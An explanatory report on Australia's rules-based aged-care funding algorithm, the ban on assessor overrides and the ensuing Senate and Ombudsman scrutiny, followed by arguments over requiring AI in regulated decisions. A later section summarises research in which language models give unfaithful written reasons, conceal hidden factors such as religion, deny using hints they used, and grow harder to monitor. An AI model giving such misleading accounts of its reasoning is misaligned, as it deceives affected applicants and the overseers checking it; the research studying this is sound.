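An assessor interviews the older person, usually at home, though one assessment in four takes place by phone (Weisenberger, 2026, *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*). The assessor enters the answers into a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The form includes 11 clinical instruments, which are standard questionnaires and tests that researchers have validated separately. They cover topics such as memory, mobility, depression and incontinence, and the assessor uses only those the person's circumstances call for.

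A classification algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level, and another algorithm sets a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money. The national audit office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the classification algorithm as "rules-based". It applies fixed instructions and does not revise them as new cases arrive. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers: what the person can physically and mentally do, how well their present arrangements meet the resulting needs, and "compounding factors", which make their care more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help.

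Two hypothetical women, both 84, cannot shower safely alone. One lives with a daughter who helps her every morning, and the other lives alone without help. They look the same in the first layer but differ in the second, so they may get different funding. If the woman who lives alone also has a complicating illness, the third layer may use regression equations to change her result again.

Finally, an "assessment delegate" formally approves the services and funding level. The decision carries the delegate's name, but the delegate cannot choose a different level. At a Senate inquiry in 2026, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not override the result and the algorithm did not use their written observations. The answer, as Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* summarises it, was that they are there to run the algorithm.

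### Why the delegate has to accept the result

The duty comes from the Aged Care Act 2024 and the rules made under it. Section 78 of the Act requires delegates to decide funding levels according to criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets out the criteria for each level. The department concluded that, under these criteria, delegates cannot choose an ongoing level other than the one the algorithm produces.

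The Senate inquiry heard that, before delivering its 2024–25 budget in May 2024, the government had decided to remove the override. Many assessors learned of this much later. HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, writes that they had expected to be able to apply their clinical judgement to the algorithm's results. The department issued a revised manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the new law took effect, and prepared talking points for officials to use when phoning the assessment organisations about it.

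The manual still lets assessors override the result to recommend residential care or certain short-term programs, such as end-of-life care at home. They may not use an override to move someone between levels of ongoing support, such as from level 3 to level 4. That step was worth about A$7,700 a year in November 2025. According to the talking points, there is no exception for First Nations people, although assessors should consider using culturally appropriate instruments during the interview.

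The software let assessors override a level despite the ban, but prompted them for a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise them with the assessor's employer as part of managing the employer's contract. It promised to take a "supportive and educational approach" at first. But the organisations that employ assessors hold five-year contracts worth a total of A$1.5 billion, so they have good reason to discourage overrides.

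Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that section 81-10 contains nothing about overriding assessments. Scarr sits on the Senate committee that scrutinises such rules, and said there had been no suggestion that guidelines would forbid overrides. The department's interpretation may still be right. If a rule lists everything a person needs to qualify for level 4, a delegate has no power to approve level 4 for someone who doesn't meet the list, even if the rule doesn't mention overrides. The objection applies better to the way Parliament learned of the change, since a senator could have read the whole rule without noticing its effect on assessors.

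An internal email of 19 October 2025 acknowledges that the rules spell out the first two layers but not the third, the regression equations. A person whose result depended on the equations could argue that the rules had not "prescribed" the method that decided her funding. The department might answer that the rules' reference to the method is enough. Either way, she could not have worked out her level from the published law, whereas Carmen Campbell could have worked out her result from the American disability grid.

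### What the trial data could support

The department often cites a trial that began in April 2023. Over three months, assessors completed 22,002 assessments with the new form, and the department used the results to develop its classification system. It also hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data.

Taylor Fry considered whether the data were complete, reliable and representative enough to build a classification system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. It did not review the modelling or examine whether the system would perform well enough "to remove the role of a human decision-maker", a question it described as outside its scope. Its opinion depended in important part on the possibility that a human would still make the final decision. It also urged the department to validate the data further and not to rely on that opinion alone.

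Assessors used the two incontinence scales and the depression scale in fewer than 3% of assessments, or at most about 660 people for each scale. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for those instruments. That explanation is reasonable, but the trial still provided much less evidence about people with severe incontinence or depression than the headline figure of 22,002 suggests. Assessors also rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them of the tests' importance.

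Taylor Fry advised that such a system should run for a period without directly affecting funding. The department gained further experience before the launch, and says that more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm. But the Aged Care Guide, an information service for families, reports evidence to a Senate hearing that nobody trialled the algorithm before the rollout. Both statements may be true, because the department could have collected answers on a form and adjusted the algorithm to fit them without testing whether the final version gives the right funding when nobody may correct it.

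Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* also points out that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that the errors compound. If each instrument were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, the chance that all 11 were right would be only about 57%. But most people take just a few of them. With three instruments the chance is about 86%, and a small error may not change the funding level. Finding out how often the final level is wrong would require comparing a sample of levels with careful expert assessments or with the care people later turned out to need. According to Open Forum, no studies have made the second comparison.

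### Complaints and reviews

Complaints soon reached Parliament. In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the IAT, called the final system a betrayal of the group's intentions. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of wrong results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers earn more when their clients get higher funding, but they also see how clients are affected when funding runs out.

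Older people can ask the department to review a funding level within 28 days of receiving the decision. They made 989 requests in the first five months, or about 200 a month, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, or about 14 a month, according to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by Batt, a member of parliament. The increase is too large to dismiss, but a new scheme with new funding levels would probably have led to more disputes even if assessors had kept their discretion.

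The Aged Care Guide gives these outcomes:

| Outcome of the review request | Number |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the 224 decisions that they either affirmed or altered. As with Idaho's care budgets, this isn't the algorithm's error rate. It also doesn't prove that reviewers overruled the algorithm. The department reads the law as requiring reviewers to apply the same criteria as the delegate, so many of the decisions presumably changed because someone corrected a wrong or incomplete answer and the algorithm then gave a different level.

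### Who is responsible for a wrong level

The department's talking points include the question of how anyone can know that the algorithm will be right once assessors lose their clinical judgement. The suggested answer mentions the 22,000 assessments and says that assessors play "a critical role" by using their judgement and communication skills to complete the form. On this view, a wrong level usually comes from a wrong input, so the remedy is to correct the input. A delegate has 42 days from the decision to request a correction.

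This must be true of some cases. An 84-year-old who is proud of coping alone may tell a stranger on the phone that she showers without trouble, and a good assessor would ask further questions. But the same wrong level could have other causes, for which the assessor is not responsible:

| Cause of the wrong level | Who could have prevented it | Would correcting the form help? |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor recorded a wrong answer | The assessor or their employer | Yes |
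| The form has no place for an important fact | The department | No |
| An equation gives an illness too little weight | The department | No |
| The level is right under the rules but pays for too little care | The government, through its rules and budget | No |

In the last three rows, the assessor has done the job properly and the delegate has obeyed the law. The department can say that it applied the rules equally to everyone. Like the woman with the score of 44, the older person may be unable to point to a mistake that a reviewer could correct. The older person is better placed than that woman in one respect, because the government owns this algorithm and cannot use a vendor's secrecy as an excuse for withholding it.

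A ban on overrides may also shift assessors' discretion to the answers they enter. An assessor who is sure that a man needs level 5 cannot choose that level, but she can decide whether to record that he washes himself "with some difficulty" or "with help". If assessors learn which answers raise the level, some might adjust their answers to get the level they think is right. This would be harder to detect than an override with written reasons, and it would distort the data that the department plans to use to improve the algorithm.

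### The Ombudsman's findings and the department's case

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the national government, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers led to a result. The department had also not followed the two Robodebt Royal Commission recommendations on automated decisions, which were to publish the algorithms and set up a body to audit them.

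The Ombudsman said that, without more transparency, the IAT was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a departmental official had written that experts could scrutinise the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". Both descriptions are fair, because an expert who has the regression equations can follow them but an older person with only the published rules cannot. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, shortly before the report appeared, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

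The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people got the wrong result. It therefore cannot support the claim in The Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) that the algorithm "is consistently underassessing care need". The department also cannot cite the investigation as evidence that the algorithm is accurate. The Ombudsman noted that the department's trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

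The Ombudsman recommended that Parliament let delegates substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. This power would be needed even if the algorithm were very accurate, because some people will have circumstances its designers did not foresee, and an official who notices this currently cannot override the result.

The department argues that aged-care funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. Under the old arrangements, two people with the same needs could get different funding because they met different assessors. If assessors could override the tool and moved 10,000 people from level 3 to level 4, spending would rise by about A$77 million a year, and the people with the most forceful relatives might benefit first. Overriding priority categories is a harder problem,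 because moving one person up a queue makes others wait longer.

These are good reasons to control overrides, for example by requiring assessors to justify each one in writing and checking how often each assessor uses them, but weaker reasons to ban them completely. If the government wants to limit spending, it can set lower amounts for each level and defend them openly. Assigning someone a level that is too low also saves money, but it does so by withholding care that nobody decided that person should go without. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT, along with long waits and higher prices, among the causes of older people's faster decline, so some of the savings may be offset by spending on residential care.

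### The attempt to restore the override

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced a bill in June 2026 to restore human override. The Greens and David Pocock co-sponsored it, and the Senate passed it on 2 July. As Aged Care Insite describes the bill, qualified assessors could overturn a result only if they believe the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. That protects older people from a second official who might cut their funding, but it also makes the department's worry about cost more realistic.

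The government lacks a majority in the Senate but has one in the House of Representatives, and a bill must pass both. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accuses the government of blocking the bill in the House. In late October the Ombudsman still said the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions.

Ministers have offered narrower changes. A "rapid review" in June covered the priority settings but not human oversight, according to The Weekly SOURCE (2026), an industry newsletter. The department "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation to change the law and pointed to an escalation process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of the funding levels and priority categories, and expects to publish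 the results in the first half of 2027.

How much the January route helps will depend on what counts as exceptional (Idaho's undefined "health and safety" test is a poor precedent) and whether the reviewer can depart from section 81-10. If the reviewer can only rerun the algorithm with better answers, the new route will add little to the existing one.

A separate, broader private member's bill would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review for automated decisions in aged care, disability support and other national services, according to Wright's *No more Robodebt* (2026).

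### When a computer's output counts as an official's decision

Aged-care delegates must approve a funding level, but other Australian statutes let a computer program make a decision that is legally attributed to an official. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions under social security law. The Act treats each decision as the department head's own, even though the department head may know nothing about the person concerned.

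This fiction is useful to the department, and it also gives the person a decision to appeal against and an official who must answer the appeal. But the clause doesn't require anyone to understand the result, and it doesn't set a standard of accuracy for the program. The Migration Act 1958 has a similar clause with a partial safeguard. If the program was not working correctly, the minister may replace its decision with one more favourable to the applicant. This safeguard would not apply if the program worked as its designers intended but they had misjudged something.

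Without such a clause, it can be unclear whether a machine's output is a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer had asked the Australian Taxation Office to waive interest on his debt. An official entered details into a template, which generated a letter saying that the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 and that this figure included the interest. He paid it, but the office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

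Two of the three Federal Court judges ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter looked like a decision, but it was not one, because the official had never concluded that the office should waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how governments now make decisions, and that people should be able to rely on what an agency formally tells them. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

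Kerr's view is more attractive to a taxpayer. Under the majority's rule, an agency can disown a generous letter because no human meant it, even though the agency chose the template and could have had someone read the letter first. The rule probably doesn't help an older person who wants to argue that no human mind chose her funding level, because a delegate who reads "level 3" and approves it has reached a conclusion, even if the law allowed only one. If she did persuade a court that there was no decision, she would have no funding level until the department made a decision.

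### Disability funding in Australia and prior authorisation in American Medicare

Australia plans to use a similar approach in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. An assessor will use a questionnaire called I-CAN to measure a person's support needs, and a program will convert the results into a budget. In December 2025 Guardian Australia reported that staff would have no discretion to change the budget. *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that the algorithm had not been validated or approved by the medical device regulator by September 2026. Validation is the right test for a program that sets budgets, though device approval may not be. The government still has time to run the program for a while without using it to set anyone's funding, as Taylor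 Fry suggested for aged care.

The United States chose a different arrangement for WISeR, a trial in Medicare, the country's health insurance program mainly for people over 65. The trial was due to run in six states from January 2026 to the end of 2031. Under the design published in 2025, technology companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or misuse, such as some skin substitutes and knee operations. Doctors can seek approval before treatment or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it.

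Under the American rule, a program may help to approve a request quickly, but a suitably qualified human clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. This requires human review where a mistake is most likely to harm the patient. Unlike the Australian delegate, the clinician can disagree with the program, so their signatures mean different things.

However, the American clinician works for a company that earns a share of Medicare's savings, so the company gains when the clinician agrees with a refusal. The design provides for adjusting those payments based on the quality of the company's work, and patients keep their usual rights of appeal. An Australian delegate gains nothing from a low funding level but cannot raise it.

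## Requiring advanced AI in regulated decisions: the arguments in 2026

An expert with the equations behind Australia's aged-care algorithm can follow every step to a funding level. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which calculates its answers using billions of numbers adjusted during training. According to Caputo, US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Given how widely governments already use AI, a law requiring a large model for decisions about benefits or loans is plausible.

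Such a model could also generate a letter to the woman with the score of 44. The letter might say that her medical report shows good movement in her spine and that she can sit for six hours. It would look much like the letter Eldridge received in 1972, but it might not describe what produced the result.

### Why a model's written reasons can be wrong

A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Nothing in that process forces the explanation to match the calculation behind the answer. Many recent models write out their working, or "chain of thought", before they answer. The working can influence the answer, because each new word depends on the words before it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that the working tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, but that some models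 keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model may not need any working to decide a routine benefit claim, and in that case the working is a poorer guide to how it reached the decision.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available models in 41,832 runs. Depending on the model, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Tests in 2025 had found 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. These figures are rough, since three ways of judging the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

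Young also counted keywords and found that about 87.5% of the workings acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. An applicant would normally receive only the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) places the explanation shown to users furthest from the model's computation, after the raw working and any summary of it. Each step can lose information or make the reasoning look tidier than it was.

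Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a test much closer to a regulated decision. They asked seven models to decide loan applications, changing one detail at a time. Given two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing debts too high for his income, and approved the other, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same debts. Over 2,500 applications, it approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed between versions, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

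These are older models, but newer ones are not necessarily easier to check. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which can also complete many more tasks without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of past models, though still legible and informative.

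### What a duty to give reasons would then require

The rejected borrower's letter would cite his debts, which are real. He could spend two years paying them off, but an applicant with identical debts got the loan. American and EU law both require the explanation to match the actual scoring, so a lender that sends out whatever explanation its model writes can't know whether it is complying.

Officials also give reasons that are not their real ones, as Caputo points out, and courts have difficulty finding out what they were thinking. A false reason matters less if the law leaves no choice. If a statute denies a benefit to anyone with savings above $10,000 and a claimant has $15,000, the refusal is correct whatever happened inside the model. A false reason matters much more if the decision requires judgment or the hidden factor is one the law forbids, such as religion.

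An agency can run a model again with one fact changed, which it cannot do with an official. If the woman's letter says that she lost the money because she can sit for six hours, the agency can change six hours to one. If the score stays at 44, that fact alone did not decide the result. Caputo recommends checking stated reasons against the system's behaviour in similar cases, and a legal duty to give reasons could require this test before the letter goes out. The test would miss any factor that nobody thought to change. Asking the model to explain its result is no substitute, because *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites reasoning models that used a hint but generated text denying they had seen it.

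Having a second AI check the reasons may not help much either. Li and colleagues gave three AI judges some computer code, another model's security analysis of it and the correct answer. The judges labelled only 4 of 34 wrong analyses "incorrect".

### Accuracy, consistency and speed

The best argument for requiring AI is that people make many mistakes too. Coglianese gives the example of the US Veterans Administration, which chose an AI system to identify veterans at high risk of suicide because the system did this better than experienced psychiatrists. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, published in 2025, radiologists who used AI found 29% more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists working in the usual way, and had 44% fewer scans to read. The radiologists still made the decisions, so the Swedish result supports requiring hospitals to run the program but not requiring doctors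 to follow its output.

Justifying a duty to follow an AI's output requires evidence that people make the results worse when they can depart from it. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people tended to make the results worse when the AI was more accurate than they were.

Evidence about language models in regulated decisions is less favourable. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) found that language models sorted job applications reasonably well but with significant demographic bias, and that a model built for hiring could be both accurate and fair. A law that required only "advanced AI" might therefore lead employers to use a language model when a model built for hiring could be fairer.

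One model can treat people more consistently than thousands of officials can, as the Australian department argues for its aged-care algorithm. Coglianese adds that designers must define a system's objective precisely, which could keep the system closer to what the legislature wanted. But a model can also apply an irrelevant criterion consistently. In the loan experiment, two Google models approved applications written in a formal tone 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often. A human loan officer might also favor formal writing, but under a mandate an applicant who writes informally couldn't try a different officer.

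Another argument for requiring advanced AI is that it could decide claims faster. The US Social Security Administration handles as many as 2.5 million disability claims a year, and a correct payment helps a claimant less if it arrives after they have been evicted. Difficult refusals could still be left to people, who would have more time for them.

### How a more accurate tool can leave more errors

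Suppose that officials decide 1,000 cases and get 100 wrong, while an AI would get only 50 wrong. People can appeal against either. When an official has made the mistake, the file usually shows what the official believed, and appeals correct 60 of the 100 errors. When the AI has made it, nobody can say what went wrong, and appeals correct only 5:

| | Officials | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 50 |
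| Corrected on appeal | 60 | 5 |
| Errors that remain | 40 | 45 |

The AI makes half as many mistakes as the officials but leaves five more people with a wrong result. Different numbers could reverse this. If appeals corrected more than 10 of the AI's errors, it would leave fewer errors uncorrected than the officials do. An AI that got only 30 cases wrong would do better than the officials even if no appeal succeeded. People whose appeals succeed also suffer while they wait, and the officials make twice as many wrong decisions to begin with.

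Still, a legislature that compares 100 with 50 is comparing the wrong numbers. The appeal statistics would also be misleading, because a fall in successful appeals from 60 to 5 would look like a great improvement. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) found a related pattern between 2016 and 2024. Countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. These governments may be better at fixing failures internally, but their failures may also be less likely to become public.

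### Updates and shared mistakes

A printed table gives the same answers until the legislature amends it, but a vendor can replace a model overnight. Suppose the old and new versions each approve 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, but 300 people who would have passed now fail and 300 others pass instead. The statute and the approval rate have not changed, and the 300 who now fail cannot know that the old version would have approved them. A model that nobody updates can also go wrong. Caputo gives the example of a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which may judge claims from people with long COVID poorly.

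Making a model compulsory also spreads its errors across all officials' decisions. If one of 50 officials misunderstands a rare disease, about 2% of the claimants who have it will get the wrong decision, and some of them may succeed by applying again. If all 50 must follow one model that makes the same error, every claimant with the disease will get the wrong decision each time they apply. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that several firms can make worse hiring decisions overall by sharing one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own method. A mandate would make such sharing compulsory.

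One advantage of shared mistakes is that the agency can correct them together. If one of the five successful appeals in the example revealed the misunderstanding about the disease, the agency could search for everyone else with the disease and reopen their cases. The number of remaining errors might then fall from 45 to well below 40. But the agency would have to treat a successful appeal as evidence about other people, which the department behind Robodebt did not do.

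### Outputs that people can check without understanding the model

Some results are easy to check even if nobody understands how the model reached them. Suppose published rules set a benefit at $600 a month, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. An AI reads a claimant's payslips and awards her $350. She earned $500, which is $300 over the threshold, so she should lose $150 and receive $450. Anyone with the payslips can find this mistake and see that the AI must have counted $700 in earnings. For decisions like this, the appeal rate need not fall.

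The same approach works for part of a harder decision. A law could let the AI extract facts from a medical file, with a page reference for each, and have a published formula determine the result. The claimant could then dispute the facts, as the American disability grid allowed Carmen Campbell to do. Findings such as whether she could do "light work" would still require judgment. And no one can recompute a forecast that a defendant will commit a crime, because no rule determines the right answer.

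### Caputo's file, notices and audits

Caputo would deal with opaque models mainly by changing what agencies must record. For each important AI system, an agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" with details such as the system's purpose, data, tests, error rates for different groups, later changes and the officials responsible. It would also record how much discretion human reviewers have and whether they use it. The dossier would become part of the record that a court examines, so a claimant could argue that the tests were inadequate.

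This would have helped in Idaho by forcing the department to admit in writing that it had never validated its budget tool. It would help less with a secret formula like the one in Houston, because a vendor could still withhold information as long as the agency explained why. But Caputo would let courts order confidential disclosure to a challenger's experts, and thinks a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide people's rights.

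When an update materially changes outcomes, the factors behind them, the effects on different groups or the model's basic design, the agency would have to revise the dossier, announce the change and explain its likely effects. The approval rate alone would not reveal the applicants who changed places in the example, but the agency could find them by running both versions on the same old cases. Caputo describes these requirements as lighter than a full public consultation, but also argues that a material change in effect amends the rule and should go through the existing procedure for amendments. For a binding rule, that procedure usually includes consultation, so it is unclear how much lighter the process would be.

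Courts would presume that the technical parts of a decision were reasonable if the agency had met specified audit standards. A claimant could rebut the presumption by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the audit had missed. Auditors inside the agency would do the first checks, followed by outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

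Judges can check whether an audit took place far more easily than they can evaluate a neural network. But if the audit measured only the model's own accuracy, the AI in the appeal example would pass easily, and the court would defer to a system that left more people with wrong decisions than the officials had. The standard should include how many errors remain after appeals. A single benefits claimant would also find the presumption hard to rebut, since she would need an expert and enough similar cases to show a pattern.

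The plan also depends on audits continuing to work. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, considers how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation could deteriorate as AI improves. Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about monitoring their models' reasoning. No company reported all five measures that Davies and Bearman recommend, and outsiders often cannot repeat the companies' private tests. An agency's auditor who relied on those disclosures would have little basis for certifying the reasons in a benefits letter.

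### Who should answer for a compulsory tool

Laws that require both a tool and a responsible person can make that person answer for judgments they did not really make. Niu compares modern officials to Chinese emperors who formally decided everything but depended on ministers to select and draft what they saw. An official who signs an AI's recommendation keeps the authority, but whoever controls the system makes the practical judgment. Niu proposes adding deliberate checks to the process and keeping records of them.

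This argument applies differently to a duty to use the AI and a duty to follow it. An official who must use the AI can fairly be held responsible for ignoring an obvious mistake, if there was time to read the file. An official who must follow it has no choice, so a law that blamed them for the result would punish them for obeying. The same applies to a bank required by statute to use a particular model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) treats strict liability for organisations that deploy AI agents as an open question, and warns that it could deter them from using agents if they cannot manage or insure the risk. A bank required to use the tool could not avoid the risk by refusing it.

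It makes more sense to hold vendors liable, because they can fix the model. If each of the 45 remaining errors per 1,000 cases cost its victim $2,000, strict liability would cost the vendor $90 per case. The vendor would probably add this to its price, so the government would at least see what the errors cost. But the vendor should not have to pay for harm caused by the threshold of 50 or the ban on officials overriding the score, since it didn't choose either rule.

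The state that imposed the mandate did make those choices, and it also saves the money. It could compensate injured people without requiring proof of carelessness, then recover from the vendor if the model was defective. The United States has a partial precedent in vaccines, which its states require for schoolchildren. Since 1988 a federal fund, financed by a tax on each dose, has paid people injured by certain vaccines without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless.

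This seems the fairest arrangement for a duty to follow, but it has two weaknesses. Taxpayers would bear the cost, so the agency would have little reason to improve unless some of the money came from its own budget. The claimant would also still have to show that the decision was wrong, and strict liability doesn't help her much if nobody can explain the output and no published rule determines the answer. The state would also need to have someone re-examine her case independently, with the freedom to reach a different result.

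### A ban on opaque models

A government could instead forbid officials to rely on any model they cannot explain. France already does something close to this for decisions that an algorithm makes alone. A ban protects people who cannot pay for an expert, and it doesn't depend on the quality of an audit.

Banning an opaque model would also do harm if the model were very accurate. If it got only 10 of 1,000 cases wrong, it would leave 10 errors even if appeals corrected none of them, compared with 40 under the officials. The ban would therefore leave at least 30 more people with wrong decisions, and none of them would know that the ban was the reason.

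A narrower ban would avoid most of that drawback. The legislature could let officials use an opaque model but not require them to follow its refusals or reductions unless someone can recompute the result. Officials could still accept its approvals automatically, as the American Medicare trial allows. If evidence later showed that officials' overrides did more harm than good, the legislature could reconsider.

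### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

AI company leaders argued publicly about a broader version of this question in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in a February interview that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

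Dean Ball of OpenAI argued in October that many people in the AI industry expect machines to take over from humans as the driving force in society. They expect this because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, later wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

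Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he opposes AI governing society but often supports AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. He wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with that criticism. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable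 superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

Amodei's distinction is useful for cars and drugs but doesn't settle whether a law should require officials to follow an AI. If a model set an 84-year-old's care funding, it would be completing a task from beginning to end, and the government would be using the result to govern her. A parliament could approve this democratically. Calls for human control don't settle the question either, because ministers could keep full control over which model to use while forbidding the assessor who visits her to correct its result.
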